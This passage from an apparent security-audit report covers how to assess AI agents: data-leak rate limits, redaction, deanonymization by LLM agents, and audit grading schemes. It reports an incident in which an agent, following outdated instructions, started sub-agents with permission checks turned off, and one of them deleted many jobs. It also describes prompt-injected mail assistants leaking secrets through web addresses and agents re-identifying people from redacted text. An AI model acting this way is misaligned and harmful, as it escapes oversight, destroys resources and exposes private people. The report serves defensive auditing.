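The mail assistant can fall at either end of this scale. If it writes its own addresses, it can leak about 178 bits a second, which is a high rate. At one character per request, it leaks only about 0.014 bits a second, which is too slow for the criteria to require a record, but a six-digit login code would leak within the hour.

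The *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* says that no specific policy justifies the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bits a second, and it gives two examples of how the right limit depends on the asset. The first is an archive of up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. The guide considers a channel of 10,000 bits a second tolerable here, although that is 100 times the "high" threshold, because it would leak less than 0.2% of the archive in an hour and auditors would be very likely to detect such a long leak. The second example is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for about 8 hours. At 0.1 bits a second, the key leaks in under 11 minutes, which leaves the thief most of the 8 hours to use it. For this key the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second, one five-millionth of the rate it accepts for the images.

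Even the image archive may contain a short secret. According to the guide, information about where the images came from may be more sensitive than the images themselves and may need separate protection.

Because the right limit depends on the setting, the guide says nobody can choose it while designing or evaluating the system. It recommends delays that a security administrator can adjust, where practical. Audits of agent products have the same problem. A vendor can report the product's rate limit, but only the customer knows whether the agent will handle old delivery notices or login codes.

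### Why an average rate is not enough

In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) object to relying on long-run rates alone. They describe a channel where the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its long-run rate is zero, but it delivers the first 4 bits in 15 units of time. An agent limited to 10 requests in its lifetime would also have a long-run rate of zero and could still leak a login code.

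Their "small message criterion" therefore covers how many bits can leak, how quickly and how accurately. Accuracy matters because a misspelled name may still identify a customer, whereas a key with one wrong character won't work. But if each character has 37 possible values, a thief with one wrong character in a 40-character key has only 1,440 corrections to try, so the error gives less protection than it seems to.

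*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and systems that only a fast, continuous leak can compromise. The firm's login codes belong in the first group. US government guidance no longer prescribes a maximum bandwidth for covert channels. Under the control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, organisations set their own maximum and reduce covert channels to it. This avoids imposing one threshold on every asset, but an organisation that hasn't worked out what it is protecting could still choose a useless limit.

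### Limits for very large assets

Rate limits are most useful for protecting very large files, such as a language model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments where it keeps its models' weights.

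The weights take up several terabytes, so a thief has to either move the data fast enough to attract attention or spend a long time moving it. Anthropic can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. It eventually aims to set the limits so low that an attacker would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems.

A rate limit helps protect the weights because they are so large. If a hypothetical limit cut the transfer speed from 1 gigabit to 10 megabits a second, copying 2 terabytes would take 18.5 days instead of about 4.4 hours. The 10,000-character message would still take only 8 milliseconds to send. Ignoring rate limits in a yes/no checklist would therefore make little difference when assessing the message, but would leave out a substantial protection for the weights.

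Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic has come to its aim. In February 2026, Anthropic said its protections for weights did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still listed bandwidth limits among ten controls in its August report, but redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. By October, Anthropic was also testing isolated environments and planned to run models in some of them.

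Setting a limit can help even if the limit is too high. Anthropic found that it first had to understand what data was leaving its systems, and that doing so improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The mail assistant's firm would likewise have to learn how many requests a normal day's work needs, and could then investigate days with an unusual number.

Detection matters because a rate limit only buys time:

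> most that can leak = characters per request × requests per hour × hours until someone stops it

If the firm checks the assistant's requests once a week, up to 1,680 characters could leak at one character per request, enough for 42 keys. With open addresses, up to 13.4 million characters could leak. A daily check would reduce the 1,680 characters to 240, or six keys. To protect even one key, the firm would have to stop the leak within 4 hours or replace the key more often than every 4 hours.

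### Payments and deletions

A limit on data flow helps when each request reveals only a small part of a secret, but the first payment or deletion can do all the harm. A cap of 10 payments an hour would not stop one payment that empties the account. In Alhindi's test with the accounts-payable team, the attacker needed to change a supplier's bank details only once to redirect later payments.

The firm can limit such losses by capping the size of each action as well as the number of actions. If an agent can make 10 payments an hour of up to $500 each, and someone reviews them once a day, the most it can lose before a review is $120,000. Without a limit on the amount, it could lose all the money it can reach. Holding each payment for a day would protect the firm better, because the reviewer could cancel a bad payment before any money left.

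An incident at Anthropic shows how limits on deletion can fail. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Monitoring didn't cover any of the agents, so people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

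A cap on deletions might have saved some of the jobs, but only if it covered the additional agents as well as the first one and counted jobs rather than commands, since a single command can sometimes delete many jobs. Faster detection would have helped only with jobs not yet deleted. For jobs already deleted, the harm depended on whether anyone could restore them.

### What an audit should record

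An entry such as "limited to 10 requests an hour" leaves out much of what an assessor needs. Besides the cap, the audit should record:

- **Scope.** The assessor needs to know whether the cap applies to each session, each agent or the whole firm, and whether it includes any agents that the first one starts.
- **Reset period.** A cap of 240 requests a day allows the same average as 10 an hour, but a 40-character key could leave in one burst. Even an hourly cap allows 20 requests within a minute or two if it resets on the hour, because the agent can make 10 just before the reset and 10 just after. With good timing, the key would take slightly over 2 hours instead of 4. Counting requests over any 60-minute period closes this gap.
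- **What is counted.** If the cap covers only page visits, an agent may be able to leak data through searches or image requests without using up its allowance. For actions, the assessor should record whether the cap counts commands, records or money.
- **Time to detection.** A written policy of checking logs every day doesn't prove that anyone would recognise a leak. The firm can test this by having the assistant send made-up text to a site the firm controls, then timing how long it takes someone to notice and stop it.

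For the mail assistant, a useful entry would be "10 requests in any 60 minutes across all sessions, including searches and images; staff stopped a test leak after 20 hours". If each request can reveal only one character, the firm can expect a similar leak to reveal about 200 characters. That may be acceptable for long correspondence, but it is enough to expose five keys, so the firm should keep keys and login codes out of the archive.

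## Whether redacted data still counts as private

Redaction can mean removing login keys from the archive, which can work completely, or replacing customers' names with codes, which may achieve little. Two assessors can therefore look at the same redacted archive and disagree about whether the mail assistant has access to private data.

### Four ways to redact

- **Deleting a field** removes it altogether, such as the line that holds a phone number.
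- **Replacing names with codes**, or pseudonymisation, hides who people are but keeps their records together. The assistant can still see that customer 4417 wrote in March and again in June.
- **Masking part of a value** keeps the rest, such as the year from a date of birth.
- **Adding statistical noise** changes values at random, usually in totals rather than in individual records.

The mail assistant's firm replaced names with codes. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes two ways this method can fail. The software may miss a name, and a single miss is enough to expose someone. Even if it catches every name, other details may still identify the person.

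Codes also carry a risk that deletion doesn't. If a thief identifies customer 4417 from one email, the thief also knows who wrote every other email with that code. The firm could use a new code for each email, but then the assistant could not look up a customer's earlier emails.

### Linking records to names

The best-known evidence that redacted data can still identify people is old and concerns tables rather than emails. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list included each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Hospital records that many US states shared with researchers and companies omitted names but often included postcode, birth date and sex alongside diagnoses. Anyone with both lists could match them on those three details and put names to diagnoses.

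Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate how many Americans the three details would single out. For each postcode and age band, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 19 to 24, for example, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a postcode had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted them all as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted none. In total, she counted 87% of the population as likely to be unique.

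Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found that only 61% of people were unique in 1990 and 63% in 2000, and could not explain the gap from Sweeney's higher figure. Sweeney's all-or-nothing threshold may account for part of it. If 4,380 people are spread at random over 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex, only about 37% will be unique, but her rule counts all of them as unique.

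Golle's figures also show that masking can work. Postcode, sex and full birth date together single out 63.3% of Americans. The share falls to 4.2% when the birth date is reduced to month and year, and to 0.2% when it is reduced to the year.

An attacker can't put a name to a unique record unless some other list includes the same person. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports a later test in which about 579 volunteers for a genetics project had given their postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

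Deleting birth dates and postcodes may not be enough either. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, calculated that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings could identify the right record 99% of the time, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough to identify 68% of subscribers. The researchers also compared the records with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found two very strong matches, which they could not confirm. A single film rating does not look like an identifier, so a list of fields to delete would probably have left the ratings in.

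Defenders of published data replied that a match could be wrong, because most datasets cover only part of the population and somebody outside the dataset might share the same details. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) presents a statistical model that estimates the chance that a given match is correct. Sweeney's most famous match identified the medical records of Governor William Weld of Massachusetts. The model estimates a 77% chance that this match was right, which would have risen to 99.8% if the records had included his number of children. With 15 demographic details, it estimates that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. However, among people in the US data whom the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not.

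### Language models as investigators

Linking used to take specialist software or hours of skilled work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the Netflix problem and only general instructions in plain English. From two slightly inaccurate ratings, GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method. The agents searched only 1,000 subscribers, which is far easier than searching all 480,189.

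Agents can also identify people from ordinary prose, which matters more for an archive of emails. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists in December 2025. Within weeks, Li had used models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the scientist (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Lermen, Swanson and colleagues ran an agent on 33 of the interviews and judged that it had named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026).

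Lermen and colleagues also ran a larger test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which let the researchers check the agent's answers. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. People who link their accounts aren't trying to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who are.

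For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had discussed their work publicly on Reddit. The interviews left out names and other direct identifiers, yet the five best model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then ran standard name-masking software on 143 interviews that at least one set-up had already solved. Average success fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one of 12 set-ups still solved 85% of the interviews. The software looks for names and places, but the clues were often ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time.

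The models also produced many wrong names. In the six strongest set-ups, only 18% to 45% of the suggested names were correct. Among names that the models marked as high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct, so an attacker could avoid most of the errors by using only those names. The remaining errors can also hurt people, since they attribute words to someone who didn't write them.

These success rates come mostly from people who have a lot of information about themselves online. When Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, it identified one person. Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of whom were not scientists. They found consistent matches for 43 (3.4%), but had no answer key to check them against. If the same rate applied to an archive with 1,000 customers, a thief would name about 34. At $1 to $4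 per attempt, each customer named would cost roughly $30 to $120.

The thief may not have to link the data to a person, because the agent may do it unprompted. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person without being asked in 70% to 80% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. The mail assistant can access both the archive and the web, so it could work out who a customer is while looking something up.

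### Differential privacy

Noise can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on what an attacker already knows. Under differential privacy, a program adds random noise to its answers so that each answer is almost as likely whether or not the data includes any particular person. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how close "almost" has to be:

> chance of an answer with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same answer without it

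The constant e is about 2.718. The inequality must hold for every person and every possible set of answers, and also when the two probabilities are swapped. At an epsilon of 0.1, including someone's data can make an answer at most 10.5% more likely. At an epsilon of 1, it can make an answer up to 2.7 times as likely, and at 10, about 22,000 times as likely, which protects hardly anyone. Min-entropy leakage measures how much easier a secret becomes to guess, whereas epsilon limits how much one person's data can affect the answer.

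Suppose a manager at the firm asks how many customers complained about late deliveries in March. One customer can change that count by at most 1, and the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1 ÷ ε. When ε is 0.1, the answer is typically off by about 10, so a true count of 400 might come out as 391. The manager can still plan deliveries with that figure, and it reveals almost nothing about whether customer 4417 complained.

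Someone who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would cut the typical error from 10 to about 1. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons:

> total ε = ε for the first answer + ε for the second + …

A hundred answers at 0.1 each add up to at most 10, and more refined methods can sometimes prove a lower limit. If an observer began with an even chance of being right about customer 4417, and the other records gave no clue, one answer could raise that chance to at most 52.5%. Ten answers could raise it to 73%, and a hundred to more than 99.99%. The firm can set a total budget of, say, 1 and have the software refuse questions after the tenth.

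This method doesn't suit the mail assistant's work. The assistant may have to tell customer 4417 whether her parcel left on 3 March, and the answer depends entirely on her record. Noise strong enough to hide her record would also make the reply useless.

Some tools add noise to the words of individual texts. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, tested one that uses a looser form of differential privacy, with epsilon set to 11. They counted a person as re-identified if an AI attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the search to fewer than about five people. When the texts stated these details explicitly, the attacker re-identified 88% of people after the tool added noise, compared with 99% in the original texts.

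### Different answers for one archive

The mail assistant's archive replaces names with codes but keeps job titles, dates and signatures. Suppose customer 4417 wrote on 12 March to complain that a delivery of vaccines was late, and signed off as the senior vet at a clinic in a named town. An online directory might list 12 vets in that town, three of them senior, and one of the three might have posted a review the next day about late vaccines. If the signature includes a direct phone number, a single search may be enough to identify the customer.

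Now suppose the same email contained a 40-character login key, which the firm replaced with the word "removed". A computer generated the key at random, so nothing else in the email helps a thief guess it.

| Secret | What the firm removed | What a thief can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Login keys | the whole key | nothing, if the firm found every copy |
| Customers' identities | names | job titles, dates, signatures and codes that connect messages |
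| Prices and disputes | nothing | everything |

A graded audit that rates the archive "redacted" or "medium" gives all three secrets the same grade. A yes/no checklist would do better here if it asked about each secret separately, because the assistant cannot see login keys but can see enough to identify some customers. For legal purposes, it is often right to simply treat redacted data as private. Krčo and colleagues note that European data protection law still covers records stripped only of direct identifiers.

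### When redaction works

Redaction can sharply reduce harm when the secret is a distinct item and the firm tests whether the removal worked. Krčo and colleagues tested four tools on texts with a single direct identifier, such as a phone or card number, written in the usual way. The best tool, a language model, missed 1% of these identifiers, and the worst, which adds noise to words, missed 33%. When each text contained one direct identifier and five other details, the average re-identification rate across all the tools was 44%, and it rose to 69% when the texts expressed those details in non-standard ways.

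The study didn't cover login keys. A firm can search for the exact text of any key it issued itself. For other keys, it could plant 1,000 fakes in a copy of the archive, written in the various ways that real correspondents write them, and count how many survive redaction. If none do, the miss rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the fakes resemble the real keys. Even then, an archive that once held 500 keys could still contain one or two, so the firm should also cancel every key it finds and ask suppliers to do the same.

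Identities are harder to remove, but firms can do better than masking names. Wen and Li trained a small model to mark the phrases that had helped attackers. Deleting those phrases, less than 3% of the text, cut attackers' average success rate from 75% to 35%. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li and Li (2026) rewrite revealing passages and check that the new version keeps the useful content. The mail assistant might still work less well, because it may need the same details that identify a customer to answer her.

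The firm can test this kind of redaction too, by giving a web-searching agent 100 coded conversations and asking who wrote them. That would cost $100 to $400 at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid. The firm holds the key that matches codes to customers, so it can check whether the names the agent suggests are right, which researchers often can't do.

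## What pass/fail hides, and whether assessors agree on grades

An audit gives more detail if it asks about login keys, identities and prices separately, and if it grades each answer instead of marking it yes or no. The detail is useful only if a second assessor with the same facts would give roughly the same grades. US federal agencies have tried both yes/no answers and grades in yearly audits of their own computer security, and ended up with a mixture.

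### Seven passes out of 23

Each large agency has an inspector general, an independent watchdog who evaluates its information security every year. The inspectors' council, CIGIE, describes how the method changed in CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024). Before 2015, inspectors mostly answered yes/no questions, such as whether the agency had given its staff security training. A "yes" did not show whether the training worked, so inspectors struggled to judge effectiveness consistently. Between 2015 and 2017 the government replaced the questions with five levels:

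1. The agency improvises.
2. It has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently.
3. It follows them consistently.
4. It also measures how well they work and makes changes.
5. It improves them continuously, with the help of automation.

Inspectors assign a level to each of five areas: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding and recovering. They then reduce the five levels to one verdict, "effective" or "not effective". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues the guidance, treats level 4 as effective. It encourages inspectors to pass an agency if at least three of the five areas reach that level.

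The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the results in *Cybersecurity* (2022). Of the 23 civilian agencies it covers, seven passed and 16 failed in fiscal year 2020. The table shows five of them.

| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Passed |
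| Environmental Protection Agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Passed |
| Department of Justice | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Failed |
| Office of Personnel Management | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Failed |
| Department of Commerce | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Failed |

The Department of Justice needed only one more level 4 to pass under OMB's suggested rule. The Department of Commerce, which wasn't following its own policies consistently in any area, received the same verdict. GAO argued that Congress couldn't tell from these verdicts which agencies most needed help, and recommended a more precise overall scale.

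The table also shows that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) passed and Justice failed, although Justice matched or beat it in every area. Extra steps alone wouldn't fix this reversal. The EPA's inspector general had decided that level 3 was good enough and did not test for anything higher. The Department of Energy passed with a single level 4 because its inspector general also considered other audit work. OMB allows this discretion, but GAO found that the guidance didn't explain when to use it.

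The number of agencies that pass depends heavily on the cut-off. If every inspector had followed OMB's suggested rule, only four would have passed. If level 3 had counted as effective, as an official at the Department of Labor wanted, 15 would have passed. The agencies' grades are the same in both cases, so anyone who sees only the number of passes can't tell whether a low number is due to strict inspectors or weak security.

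There is a good argument for letting the cut-off vary. CIGIE points out that a small agency with simple systems may find that level 4 costs more than it is worth, while a large intelligence agency may accept nothing below level 5. But readers then need to know which standard the inspector used, and they can't tell from the verdict "effective".

OMB rejected GAO's recommendations. It said more layers in the ratings would not give a clearer picture of the agencies, and rules about discretion would add complexity and could limit the inspectors' independence. Most of the officials from inspector general offices who commented favoured graduated overall ratings, though most opposed lowering the threshold to level 3.

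The status page for GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) lists both recommendations as open. OMB eventually accepted the recommendation for clearer guidance and revised its instructions in 2025, but GAO judged the revision insufficient. OMB plans no action on the other recommendation, for a finer rating scale, according to the latest entry, from March 2025. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) still reports only two ratings, effective and ineffective, and inspectors rated 15 of the 23 agencies ineffective in fiscal year 2022.

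### How the levels become a verdict

The formula that combines grades can matter as much as the grades. Until 2023, inspectors gave each area the level that appeared most often among its questions. In CIGIE's example, an area with three answers at level 2 and four at level 4 gets a 4. If one of the level 4 answers fell to level 2, the area would drop to 2.

Inspectors now use unrounded averages. In the same example, the slip would lower the average only from 3.1 to 2.9, so one answer can no longer move an area by two levels. However, the area that used to get a 4 now gets a 3.1, even though its security hasn't changed. Averaging also assumes that the levels are equally far apart, which OWASP warns against assuming for AIVSS scores.

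Grades can also rise because the audit covers less. The Department of Homeland Security went from level 1 to level 4 in two areas between 2019 and 2020. Its inspector general explained that the evaluation no longer included the Coast Guard, which had begun reporting to the Department of Defense instead. A firm could likewise raise an agent's grade by moving the agent's riskiest tool to a helper agent that nobody audits.

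### Deciding in advance what "partial" means

Two government schemes reduce the room for disagreement by restricting when an assessor can give partial credit.

The US Department of Defense checks contractors that handle its sensitive information against 110 requirements. A company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on the requirement's importance, so the score can fall as low as −203. A company that has almost met a requirement normally loses as many points as one that hasn't started.

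There are two exceptions. A contractor loses 5 points if it lacks multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but only 3 if it already has it for remote users and administrators. It also loses 5 points if it has no encryption, but only 3 if its encryption lacks government validation. In both cases the Department specifies what counts as partial and how many points to deduct, so assessors don't have to decide for themselves. The score still distinguishes a contractor with one minor gap from one with ten serious gaps, which a single pass or fail would not.

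The UK's Cyber Assessment Framework, which the National Cyber Security Centre publishes for organisations such as power and water companies, allows more partial grades. An assessor marks each security outcome "achieved" or "not achieved", and some outcomes also have a "partially achieved" option. For each grade, the framework lists statements that the assessor compares with what the organisation does. The partial grade gives credit for a halfway stage that improves security, and regulators can accept it for some outcomes while insisting on "achieved" for others. However, assessors have more to judge, because many of the statements take expertise to interpret.

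An agent audit could combine the two ideas by allowing "partial" only where a written test defines it. For web access, the test might be that the agent can fetch only pages chosen by the firm, on sites where outsiders can't open accounts. The mail assistant would fail this test because it can fetch any page. So would an agent under ChatGPT's old exact-address rule, which ZombieAgent got around. Assessors might still disagree about a particular site, but they would no longer have to decide whether "read-only" counts as a limit on egress.

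### When "partial" covers too much

A middle grade can make a serious danger look moderate. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Without logging in, an attacker could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, as often as they liked. That memory could contain passwords or the private key that protected the site's traffic. Version 2 of CVSS gave Heartbleed a score of 5.0 out of 10, which is rated Medium.

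Version 2 had three grades for a loss of confidentiality: none, partial and complete. "Complete" meant that the attacker could read everything on the system. Heartbleed exposed only some of the memory, and the attacker couldn't choose which part, so it counted as "partial". The formula was:

> score = (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176

Heartbleed was about as easy to exploit as a flaw can be, with an exploitability score of 10.0. Its only rated impact was a "partial" loss of confidentiality, which gives an impact score of 2.9 and an overall score of 5.0. A "complete" loss would have raised the impact score to 6.9 and the overall score to 7.8, or High. "Partial" covered both a server that leaked a few harmless files and one that leaked its private key.

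Version 3, released in 2015, corrected this but kept three grades (none, low and high). Its "high" grade includes leaks of limited information that do serious direct harm, and one of its examples is the theft of a server's private key. Heartbleed scores 7.5 under version 3. The mail assistant's firm would have the same problem if it rated a leak by the share of the archive that escapes, because a leaked six-digit login code would get a very low rating.

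### Do people give the same flaw the same score?

Federal audits can't show how often assessors agree, because only an agency's own inspector general grades it. CVSS provides a better test because many people can score the same flaw. Under its guidance, the score should not depend on who assigns it.

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), researchers surveyed 196 people who use CVSS professionally. The participants scored common kinds of flaw, including cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a website visitor's browser. They were inconsistent on three of the questions behind the score:

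- **Attack Vector:** where the attacker has to be, such as anywhere on the internet or at the machine itself.
- **User Interaction:** whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link.
- **Scope:** whether the damage can reach beyond the component that contains the flaw.

In a follow-up, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Training or experience could explain why two people disagree, but they explain much less when one person changes their own answer.

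Assessors disagreed on User Interaction and Scope even though both are yes/no questions in version 3. Those two answers alone can move the score of a typical cross-site scripting flaw, with a small loss of confidentiality and integrity, from 5.4 (Medium) to 7.2 (High).

The CVSS questions are no easier to answer for agents. When a stranger's email hijacks the mail assistant, it is unclear whether the attack needed user interaction, because nobody has to click anything but somebody at the firm did switch the assistant on. It is also unclear whether the flaw in how the assistant handles text caused a loss in a separate component, because the archive may or may not count as one. Since AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, any disagreement over these answers affects the result before the assessor has rated any agent factors.

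### Thirty agents, graded more than once

*AgentStripes* tested how reliably assessors assign the levels of its maturity model for agents, because it found no other such model that reported its reliability.

The scheme grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". An assessor rates 40 items from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The items are labelled capabilities, but most are safeguards, such as a limit on how long the agent can run or a rule that a person must approve risky actions.

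The assessor separately records how strong the evidence is. Documentation earns a credit of 0.5, code earns 0.7 in most cases, and independent testing earns 1. Each safeguard then contributes:

> credit = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence credit

A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 0.50, slightly above the 0.47 for an adequate one found in the code, even though the documented safeguard may not exist. The scheme therefore also reports ratings and evidence separately, so a reader can see whether a low score comes from a weak safeguard or weak evidence.

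The researchers applied the scheme to 30 public agent projects, using only their code and documentation. The rules require test runs for a third stripe, so no project could get more than two. Three language models rated each project from extracts totaling up to 90,000 characters. The final rating was the middle one, and a model could decline to rate anything the extracts didn't show.

Of the 18 projects that received a definite level, 17 got one stripe and one got two. The judges could not place the remaining 12 because they had not seen the files they needed. One project's documentation, for example, claimed that the agent ran code in a sandbox, but the bundle left out the code that would have confirmed it. Whenever a missing rating left one of the scheme's minimum requirements undecided, the relevant material was in the project but not in the bundle.

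The scheme reports such a project as a range, for example 0 to 1 stripe. A strict pass/fail audit would have to fail the agent for something the assessor never checked or pass it based on an unverified claim. Allowing "unknown" avoids both mistakes and shows the firm what to check next. A yes/no checklist can also allow "unknown" without using grades.

The researchers then compared the levels from different panels of judges.

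| What changed between panels | Projects with the same level |
|---|---|
| New judges, same bundle | 27 of 30 |
| New judges, and a different bundle for most projects | 11 of 22 |

Most projects get zero stripes or one, so two panels would often match by luck, and 11 out of 22 is no better than chance. But when both panels rated a safeguard in the second comparison, they gave the same rating 84% of the time and were almost never more than one point apart. The levels diverged mainly because one panel could rate a safeguard for which the other had no evidence, which a study that measured only agreement between ratings would have missed.

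Two assessors of the mail assistant could have the same trouble. If one reads the vendor's claim of "read-only web access" and the other reads the log of requested addresses, they may reach opposite verdicts even if they use the scale in the same way. Sharper definitions won't fix this, so an audit should also specify which evidence to use, such as request logs and the result of a test leak.

### Agreement on egress and personal data

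Two of the 40 safeguards concern the partial capabilities in dispute for the mail assistant: whether the agent's model is prevented from sending the agent to arbitrary web addresses, and whether the agent minimises and protects personal data. The table gives the agreement among the three judges in one panel as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.667 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

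| Safeguard | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Limited egress | 0.84 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Protection of personal data | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Approval or limits for risky actions | 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.86 |
| Separation of untrusted text | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.64 |

The figures for egress and personal data look good, but both intervals extend below 0.667. The figures also leave out the projects where the panel could not settle on a rating, 16 of the 30 for egress and 12 for personal data, and those may well be the projects where judges would have disagreed most.

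The low figure for untrusted text is partly a statistical effect, because alpha falls when nearly everything gets the same rating, and most projects got a 2. But the judges also agreed poorly on whether projects met the scheme's pass mark for this safeguard, which turns the rating into a yes or no. When one judge found that a project fell short, another agreed only 42% of the time, compared with 82% for approval of risky actions. Judges can look for an approval step in the code, but it is harder to decide whether a program keeps untrusted text "separate".

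Converting grades to yes/no answers can still remove some disagreement. Across all 40 safeguards, pairs of judges who both gave a rating differed about 12% of the time, nearly always by one point. A scale from 0 to 3 has three boundaries between neighbouring ratings, so if the disagreements were spread evenly over them, a single pass mark would leave judges split only about 4% of the time. If most of the disagreements fell at the pass mark, converting would barely reduce them. Each remaining split would also matter more, because it would separate a pass from a fail instead of a 1 from a 2.

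None of this measures accuracy, because the judges were all Claude models working from the same instructions, so they are likely to share mistakes, and no human assessor rated the projects for comparison. The researchers confirmed that 99% of the passages the judges quoted exist in the files, but not that the passages justify the ratings.

Because of an error in the scheme's rules, judges could all agree on a grade that was too high. A project could earn a 2, or "adequate", for passing a stranger's text to the model as data instead of instructions. A model may still obey instructions in data, so the agent could remain open to prompt injection. The researchers plan to cap this rating at 1 in the next version.

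A firm can test for shared mistakes by giving its assessors an agent with a known weakness. It could set up a copy of the mail assistant with an invented archive, confirm that text can leak through page addresses, and ask several assessors to audit the copy separately. If they all wrote "no" for external communication, they would all be wrong despite agreeing perfectly.

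## Whether audit results predict breaches

A useful audit gives worse marks to the systems that later cause more harm. Agents are too new to provide much evidence on this, but insurers, governments and academics have compared the results of ordinary security audits with later attacks. Their studies cover yes/no answers, graded scores and probabilities.

### Insurance questionnaires

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares firms' answers to a security questionnaire with US insurance claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Most questions allowed only a yes or no. Where a firm could give a graded answer, the analysts set a minimum and counted anything lower as "no". For one question about devices, only "75% to 100%" counted as "yes". They then calculated a ratio for each question:

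> signal strength = chance of an incident after a "no" ÷ chance of an incident after a "yes"

If the ratio is above 1, firms that answered "no" had more incidents.

| Question | Signal strength | Firms answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does software enforce secure settings on your systems? | 5.58 | 96% |
| Do you aim to fix flaws with CVSS scores of 7.0 to 8.9 within a week? | 2.19 | 24% |
| Do you send staff fake phishing emails at least once a year? | 1.76 | 89% |
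| Do you aim to fix flaws with CVSS scores of 9.0 or more within a week? | 1.57 | 53% |

The first question has by far the highest ratio, but nearly every firm answered "yes". If both figures describe the same firms, the 4% that answered "no" had about 19% of the incidents, and the rest had the other 81%. A "no" was therefore a serious warning, but firms that answered "yes" were only about 15% below the average risk.

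The results for the two questions about fixing flaws are odd, because fixing the worst flaws quickly should matter more than fixing the next worst. One explanation is that firms that promise to fix even the less severe flaws within a week are unusually well run. Marsh McLennan considered each answer on its own, so its ratios don't distinguish the effect of a safeguard from the effect of being a careful firm.

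The results for multi-factor login are odder still. Requiring it for remote access had a ratio of 1.25, but requiring it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, meaning that firms with the administrator requirement had about 18% more incidents. A second login step is unlikely to cause attacks. Firms with more to steal may be more likely to require it, or the difference may be due to chance. Firms that required it for all three of remote access, administrators and sensitive data did better, with a ratio of 1.44 compared with firms that didn't.

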